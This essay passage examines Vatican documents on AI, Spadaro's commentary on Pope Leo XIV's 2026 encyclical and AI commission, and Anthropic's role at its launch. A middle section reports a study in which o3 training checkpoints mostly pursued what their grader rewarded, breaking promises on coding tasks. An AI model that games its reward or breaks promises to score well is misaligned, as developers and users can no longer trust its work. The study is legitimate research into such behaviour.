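In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* (Faith and Philosophy, 2025), Brian Cutter argues that anyone who believes in human souls should take seriously the idea that an AGI would have one too. He puts the chance above roughly 25%, assuming that the machine's internal organisation resembles a human brain's at least abstractly. If people met aliens made of green goo who had language, art and governments, and whose nervous systems worked a little like human ones, it would be rash to deny them souls because of what they were made of. Cutter thinks a machine that resembled humans to the same degree deserves the same benefit of the doubt.

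Cutter also argues that a soul may go wherever it would have something to do. In *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, which uses Cutter's case to argue against the later encyclical, Robert Long (2026) explains that a rock would give a soul very little to work with, but a brain, or a machine organised like one, would give it plenty. Alan Turing made a similar point in a 1950 paper, writing that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do. The Vatican cites that paper for the Turing test but does not discuss this passage.

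Catholics can find a reply in what the note says about the body. If body and soul form one nature, a soul is not a separate thing that God might place in any suitable object. The aliens would be living organisms, unlike a data centre. Cutter asks his critics for this kind of difference, but they would also have to show that a soul needs a living body. That is harder, because Catholic teaching holds that angels are intelligent and have no bodies. One could answer that angels are pure spirits, so a living body might still be necessary for anything made of matter. That may be true, but the note does not argue for it.

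The facts about bodies and upbringing support a more modest conclusion, that AI is not a human kind of intelligence. Paragraph 35 goes little further than this, and the San Diego group, who call machine intelligence "alien", would agree. The bolder claim, that AI cannot think, is the one that reached most readers. Andrea Tornielli (2025) put it near the top of *AI*, a summary for the Vatican's newspaper.

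Theologians also disagree about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Instrument, Imago Dei or Figura Hominis?*, Jiménez-Rodríguez (2026) finds that some see it purely as an instrument, as the Vatican does, some see it as an image of humanity, and some think it could become an image of God. In *Could Robots Become Religious?*, Marius Dorobantu finds theology more open to religious robots than naturalism is, because naturalists tie religion closely to human bodies and evolution.

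Sister Ilia Delio objects to the whole contrast between human and artificial intelligence. In the National Catholic Reporter, Delio (2025) accuses the Vatican of outdated either-or thinking and proposes a spectrum of capacities that different systems have in different forms. She connects this with a theology few Vatican officials would accept, in which God achieves reality through evolution, including technology. Her proposal does not depend on that theology, but it leaves open where a language model falls on the spectrum and whether understanding is a matter of degree.

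Alexander Filipović (2025), in *Antiqua et nova: Anthropology and Social Ethics for our Technological Future*, makes a milder criticism. He argues that the Vatican document separates the human from the technical too sharply, because human beings only ever approach the truth with tools, and that relationships with machines might help people understand the truth. The drafters could accept most of this, since needing a tool to learn about something, as astronomers need telescopes to learn about distant galaxies, doesn't mean that the tool understands it.

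Another complaint is that the comparison is unfair. A commentary from AI and Faith observes that people also have a troubled relationship with truth, and that both humans and AI need moral guidance. The Vatican answers that reason belongs to human nature whether people use it well or badly. This position is consistent, but it counts AI's failures against AI without ever counting human failures against human intelligence.

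### Whose goals does a system pursue?

Researchers can come close to testing the Vatican's claim in paragraph 45 that AI systems, however independently they learn, "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. Such models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would do what the grader rewards or what its developers want when the two differ.

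Researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents. Some copies read that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others read the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version thus mostly did what the grader rewarded in both cases, and this tendency grew during training. The trend appeared on only some tasks, and safety training might change the result.

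One can still defend paragraph 45, since people built the grader and chose what it scores, but then "assigned" has to cover goals that nobody wanted. Developers use a score as a stand-in for what they want, and a model can learn to pursue the score instead. Højmark and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. The software used by the doctor with the chest scan could have a similar flaw and look reliable until she used it somewhere new. People, not the machine, are still responsible for such flaws, and developers, if anything, have more to answer for.

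### Positions on risk

Antiqua et Nova warns that as AI models learn more independently, people's ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish". It calls this a critical question but proposes no particular remedy.

In paragraph 53, *Antiqua et Nova* raises "significant ethical concerns" about the power that a few companies hold over the main applications of AI, which they could use for their own gain or to steer public opinion. Filipović, who otherwise thinks well of the note, regrets that it does not say what to do about this and ignores the debate on global regulation, even in the passages on war. He goes slightly too far, because the note calls for regulation in several places and repeats Francis's appeal for a ban on the use of autonomous weapons. But it leaves out the binding international treaty on AI that Francis proposed in his message for the 2024 World Day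 of Peace, though it quotes that message repeatedly.

Antiqua et Nova takes its firmest position on weapons. Paragraph 100 describes weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention as a "cause for grave ethical concern". The document endorses Francis's call to reconsider their development and prohibit their use, and quotes him: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." It asks for the highest level of ethical scrutiny for military AI in general, but not a ban.

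In the same passage, *Antiqua et Nova* raises existential risk, arguing that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It cites the fear of "some AI researchers" that such technology could threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and says the danger "demands serious attention". It does not connect this danger with the loss of control in paragraph 45, though many researchers who worry about human extinction are more concerned about loss of control than about weapons.

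In paragraph 102, *Antiqua et Nova* says that the theoretical risks deserve attention, but that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is that people with bad intentions will misuse AI. It cites the history of human atrocities as evidence. This ranking fits the document's view of AI as an extension of human power, and it was reasonable in January 2025. But it does little to account for cases like the broken promises in the o3 experiment, where nobody had bad intentions.

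The last danger, in paragraph 105, is idolatry, which here means putting something people have made in the place of God. *Antiqua et Nova* warns about people turning to AI for meaning, and says AI may prove more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak. The document argues that because people made AI and trained it on human material, those who worshipped it would be worshipping humanity. Someone who agreed with Cutter that a machine might have a soul could still call worshipping it idolatry, since Christians are not supposed to worship angels or other people either.

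## Spadaro's account of the 2026 encyclical and commission

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on 15 May 2026, a little over fifteen months after *Antiqua et Nova*. He chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of factory workers. On 16 May the Vatican announced a commission on AI drawn from seven of its bodies. On 25 May Leo took part in presenting the encyclical in the New Synod Hall, which, according to Crux, no pope had done before. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke.

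Spadaro has discussed these events in an essay, two long interviews and at least two lectures. His account of the encyclical is useful and usually accurate, but he makes the commission sound more powerful than it is.

### What the commission can do

Spadaro's essay *Magnifica Humanitas. Il Vaticano e l'algoritmo*, written before the launch, described a double move in which Leo signed the encyclical and set up the commission the next day. The official text, *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026), gives a different sequence. Cardinal Michael Czerny, the Jesuit who heads the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, established the commission, and Leo approved it at an audience on 3 May, twelve days before he signed the encyclical. The decision is dated 12 May, and only its publication came the day after the signing.

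The commission's members are Czerny's department; the dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith, for Culture and Education (Spadaro's own) and for Communication; the Pontifical Academy for Life; and the pontifical academies of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The head of each body appoints one representative. Czerny does not name them in his text. His department coordinates the commission for the first year, which the Vatican may renew "if necessary". After that, the pope chooses one of the members to coordinate for a year.

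The coordinator's task is to help members work together and exchange information about their AI projects, including policies on AI use inside the Holy See. The text does not give the commission the power to overrule a department, issue binding rules or negotiate with companies. Spadaro nevertheless told the French journal Le Grand Continent that it was "an organ of internal governance" that would also regulate the Vatican's own use of AI (Gressani 2026, *La doctrine de Léon XIV sur l'IA lue par le jésuite*). Departments may well use the commission to agree on such rules, but it cannot impose them.

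Spadaro's favourite description of the commission is "a network, not a pyramid", a form he thinks mirrors the technology. He is right that no member outranks the others, but the pope approves any change in membership and picks the body that coordinates the commission. The same body could coordinate for a second year, although Spadaro writes that a different one will take over every year.

Giovanni Tridente offers a more political explanation in the opening essay of SettimanaNews' dossier *Intelligenza artificiale*. He argues that the Academy for Life had more or less monopolised the Vatican's public discussion of AI since the Rome Call of 2020. The commission takes the subject away from a single circle with its own vocabulary and advisers, and also treats it as a matter of work, peace and inequality. His explanation seems more convincing than the comparison with computer networks, because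 seven offices sharing information would have the same structure whatever their subject. It also fits the lack of coordination that Bishop Tighe complained of in 2021.

The commission has done little in public so far. It first met on 17 June, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting*. Do Rzeczy's *Co Kościół myśli o AI?* (2026) reports that the meeting's main message was that AI should serve human dignity, the common good and the mission of the Church. On 23 November Czerny lectured on new forms of slavery at the Pontifical Lateran University. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* calls him the commission's president, though his own text creates no such office. In early December he said the commission was only just beginning and was preparing guidelines for the Holy See and for dioceses, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny,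 sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026). Guidelines for dioceses would go beyond the May text, which mentions only the Holy See.

In his essay, Spadaro asked whether the commission would examine algorithms, data and models in detail, and whether it would hear from people in industry, universities and civil society. He warned that otherwise it could become another Vatican office that produces documents about other documents. After half a year, the only product the commission has announced is a document, though that is a short time by Vatican standards.

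### What the encyclical adds to the note

Spadaro told Jacobson in June that the encyclical's "intellectual foundations" lie in *Antiqua et Nova*. In his earlier essay, he had written only that readers would come to see the note as the foundation if the encyclical took up its arguments, as early accounts suggested. When he wrote the essay, either he had not yet read the encyclical or he was respecting an embargo.

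The forecast was right about the view of the human person, since both texts hold that people's worth does not depend on how well they perform. Leo goes further than the note on politics, and Spadaro told Gressani that the encyclical is more geopolitical and more combative. The note expressed concern about the power of a few companies, while Leo reworks the principles of Catholic social teaching with those companies in mind.

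Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should leave smaller communities to do what they can do for themselves. Catholics have mostly applied it to the state. Spadaro reads paragraph 71 to mean that the large platforms are now the higher authority in digital life, because they set the terms on which people take part in public life. Leo also takes the idea that the earth's goods are meant for everyone and, in paragraph 67, extends it to patents, algorithms and digital infrastructure, which he does not want a few owners to control.

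Spadaro thinks *Rerum Novarum* worked because Leo XIII was willing to discuss wages and hours, and he looks for the same concreteness here. He finds it in several places:

- Companies that automate should take verifiable measures to protect jobs and retrain workers (paragraphs 150 to 156).
- Legislators should set age limits for children's access to digital devices and hold service providers responsible (142).
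- A decision to kill must stay under effective human control (200).
- Leo asks forgiveness for the Church's slowness to condemn slavery, in a passage on the people who label data, moderate content and mine rare earths (173 to 176).

The demand for verifiable measures is stricter than anything in the Rome Call, which has no way to check whether its signatories comply. A trade union could hold a Catholic employer to this demand.

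### People as machines, and two building projects

Spadaro's shortest summary of the encyclical is that the danger is that "humans will reduce themselves to machines", not that machines will become human. Paragraph 112 supports his claim about humans. Leo writes there that when efficiency becomes the measure of value, people are tempted to think of themselves as a project to optimise. In paragraph 92, however, technology reduces people to gears in a system. This can happen without their taking any part in it, for example when a hospital treats a patient as a risk score.

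The contrast with machines becoming human is Spadaro's own, and it leaves out some of the pope's worries. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, given at the launch, Leo XIV (2026) spoke of increasingly autonomous weapons that are practically beyond effective human control. Those weapons are dangerous whether or not machines become human, and regardless of how people see themselves.

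Spadaro explains the encyclical's politics through two biblical building projects. In the first, people with a single language build the tower of Babel. Leo uses "Babel syndrome" for the habit of translating everything, including what is mysterious about human beings, into data and profit. In the second, Jerusalem's walls are rebuilt under Nehemiah. Spadaro says Nehemiah gave each household its own stretch to repair instead of imposing a plan from above. Spadaro is therefore concerned with how to distribute the power that technology creates, rather than with being for or against technology.

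Leo's use of Nehemiah at the launch was gentler than Spadaro's. He spoke of discouraged people each doing their part, and connected this with the 2017 floods in Peru, where he learned that rebuilding also means repairing trust. Spadaro's emphasis on power is a reasonable extension, given what Leo writes about platforms. But the biblical Nehemiah arrives as the Persian king's governor, with royal letters and a grant of timber, and the households share the work because someone with authority has organised it. Spadaro does not say who would have that authority over AI companies.

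### Disarming AI

Leo said at the launch that AI "needs to be disarmed", and that he had chosen a strong word to get attention. He compared it with nuclear disarmament, which the Church has long supported, and said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. Spadaro likes the word because it moves the discussion from ethics to geopolitics. He quotes a passage from the encyclical in which Leo wants to free AI from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", which Leo finds in economic and intellectual life as well as in war.

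In war, Spadaro says, the decision to kill must rest with a person who can answer for it. In the economy, he says, technical power must not give anyone a right to govern, and companies should not use better algorithms to exploit customers or extract their health data. The third front, which he calls cognitive, is a war for people's attention and imagination.

Only the military demand is definite enough to write into a treaty. Governments can count warheads and let inspectors visit silos, but nobody has an equivalent way to verify that a company has stopped competing for attention. Spadaro told Jacobson that the Holy See "has neither armies nor sanctions" and can only propose. He pointed to *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, which he credits with changing how people talk about the climate.

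In paragraph 110 Leo adds that people must not only regulate AI but also make it *ospitale*, or hospitable. Much of Spadaro's *Intelligenza Artificiale e Cura medica* (2026), a lecture for a medical foundation in Pavia, is about this word, which shares a Latin root with the Italian word for hospital. He took it to mean that AI should serve the hospital's old purpose of taking in a wounded stranger. The English version has "welcoming and accessible", which loses the link with hospitals. Spadaro says the Vatican drafted and released the encyclical without a Latin original, so there is no Latin text to settle the difference. His reading suits a medical audience, but it is more a homily on the word than an explanation of the paragraph.

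Spadaro's account is more exact on human limits. In the June interview he said that people flourish "not in spite of limit, but often through limit", which closely follows paragraph 118, including the pope's "often". He also told medical staff in Pavia that Leo, in the same paragraph, considers it a duty to try to eliminate suffering.

### An environment, and something grown

Spadaro gave his fullest reading of the encyclical in the Rieti lecture of November 2026. He starts from paragraph 9, where Leo writes that technology is not neutral, because it takes on the face of those who conceive it, finance it, regulate it and use it. Leo's reason, in paragraph 104, is that every technical object involves choices about what to measure, what to ignore, what to optimise and how to classify people. In paragraph 110, Leo calls AI the environment in which people are immersed and a power they have to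 reckon with. Spadaro concludes that people now live in AI more than they use it.

He borrows an example from a 2021 essay by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. A system keeps an old woman company in a care home, reminds her to take her medicine and calls for help if she falls. The question is whether her family may then visit less often. The example supports his point better than the hammer he also mentions, because the system can change what her relatives feel they owe her even if they never use it.

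Spadaro infers "more than something they use" from the pope's word "environment", and he calls this consequence decisive. Leo still uses the older vocabulary as well, and at the launch he referred to "our most powerful technical instruments".

The other new idea is in paragraph 98, where Leo writes that modern AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", since developers do not design every detail but create an architecture on which the AI "grows". He adds that everyone, including the designers, knows little about how these systems work. This is a fair description of machine learning. Engineers choose a model's structure, its data and what the training rewards, and an automated process then sets the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

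Spadaro connects this with Aristotle's distinction between what grows by itself and what someone makes. People assembled looms and locomotives and could take them apart. A neural network is not alive, he says, but people now know and govern it as they do things that grow. Its makers set the conditions and wait for a result they did not design. They are still responsible for it, as a sower is for what he sows. He also says that tending a crop is different from certifying a product. For a hospital that buys software to read scans, this would presumably mean checking its results before the purchase and for as long as doctors use it.

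The comparison is useful, but it may be too kind to developers, because an AI company controls most of the conditions in which it trains a model, whereas a farmer can't control the weather.

In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican had said that people should use AI only as a tool to complement human intelligence and never misrepresent it as a person. Spadaro says that people cannot simply put AI down, which does not directly contradict the note's position that AI is not a person. A city's road network, for example, is not a person and was built for a purpose, but it shapes the lives even of residents who never drive.

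The note and the encyclical differ over control. People usually know what a tool is for, and if it does harm, they look first at whoever was using it. If AI is something grown, it may have traits that neither its makers nor its users chose. That fits badly with the note's claim that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans have assigned them. The encyclical's description is better on this point. Spadaro treats the note as the encyclical's foundation and does not address the difference.

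Olah, the invited engineer, presented a stronger challenge to the note's view that AI is not a person. He told the audience in the Synod Hall that researchers find evidence of introspection in AI models, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this meant. Olah left open a question that the note had closed, though defenders of the note could reply that "functionally" is exactly the limit it meant.

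### Anthropic's place on the platform

Spadaro's one criticism of the encyclical is that Leo sometimes treats the technology sector in "slightly too monolithic terms". He told Jacobson that some people in Silicon Valley work on AI safety for reasons similar to the pope's, even if those who pursue profit without restraint greatly outnumber them.

He is probably right about the people, though Leo addresses developers directly in paragraph 111 and says innovation can be a way of sharing in God's act of creation. But good motives may matter less than Spadaro suggests. Olah (2026) began *Address by Christopher Olah* by saying that every leading AI lab, "including Anthropic", works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed commercial survival, staying at the front of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition, which he said influence even people who sincerely mean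 well. If so, Leo has good reason to treat the companies alike, however much their employees differ.

Spadaro considered Olah's presence the most revealing detail of the launch. Olah leads research on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside AI models, and Spadaro argued that nobody can speak seriously about AI without knowing how it works. He told Gressani that the Church was speaking with Silicon Valley's more thoughtful people, not against Silicon Valley. In June he called the invitation a sign of a "wager".

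Critics saw the event as free advertising. Zambrano (2026), in *Il Papa e il miliardario ateo*, called it a very risky boost for one competitor and compared it to Leo XIII presenting *Rerum Novarum* beside Krupp, the arms manufacturer. He would have accepted a company at a seminar, but he thought the launch of an encyclical was different, and that some bishops might go home believing Claude was slightly more Catholic than other AIs. He also noted that Anthropic sells models for classified government work and had announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million, which was in tension with a call to disarm AI.

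Anthropic's military record is more mixed than that. Crux reported that the company refused in March 2026 to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction, and later offered the department its models again, at moderate cost and with safeguards.

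A Vatican official defended the choice to reporters by saying that there was one place and "you can't dialogue with everyone". This argument is weak because the Vatican's circle had already talked with OpenAI and Google. Father McGuire gave a better one, estimating that Anthropic employs about 60 of the world's roughly 100 interpretability engineers. Brian Patrick Green said in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?* that Olah was "probably the right person" out of everyone in the industry. McGuire and Green know the field, but both had taken part in talks with Anthropic, and McGuire had contributed to Claude's constitution.

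Spadaro's defence is a good argument for talking to Olah, but Zambrano objected to giving him a platform. If the Vatican wanted someone who could explain how AI models work, it could have asked a university researcher or added a second company. But an academic could not have admitted, from inside a leading lab, that the lab's incentives sometimes conflict with doing right. Olah also used part of his time to ask for outside critics who would tell companies when they fail.

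Leo not only gave Olah a seat but also thanked him by name and, "in the name of the Church", accepted what he called Olah's invitation to walk together. A rival company could reasonably see this as favouritism. No evidence has emerged that the appearance won Anthropic any customers.
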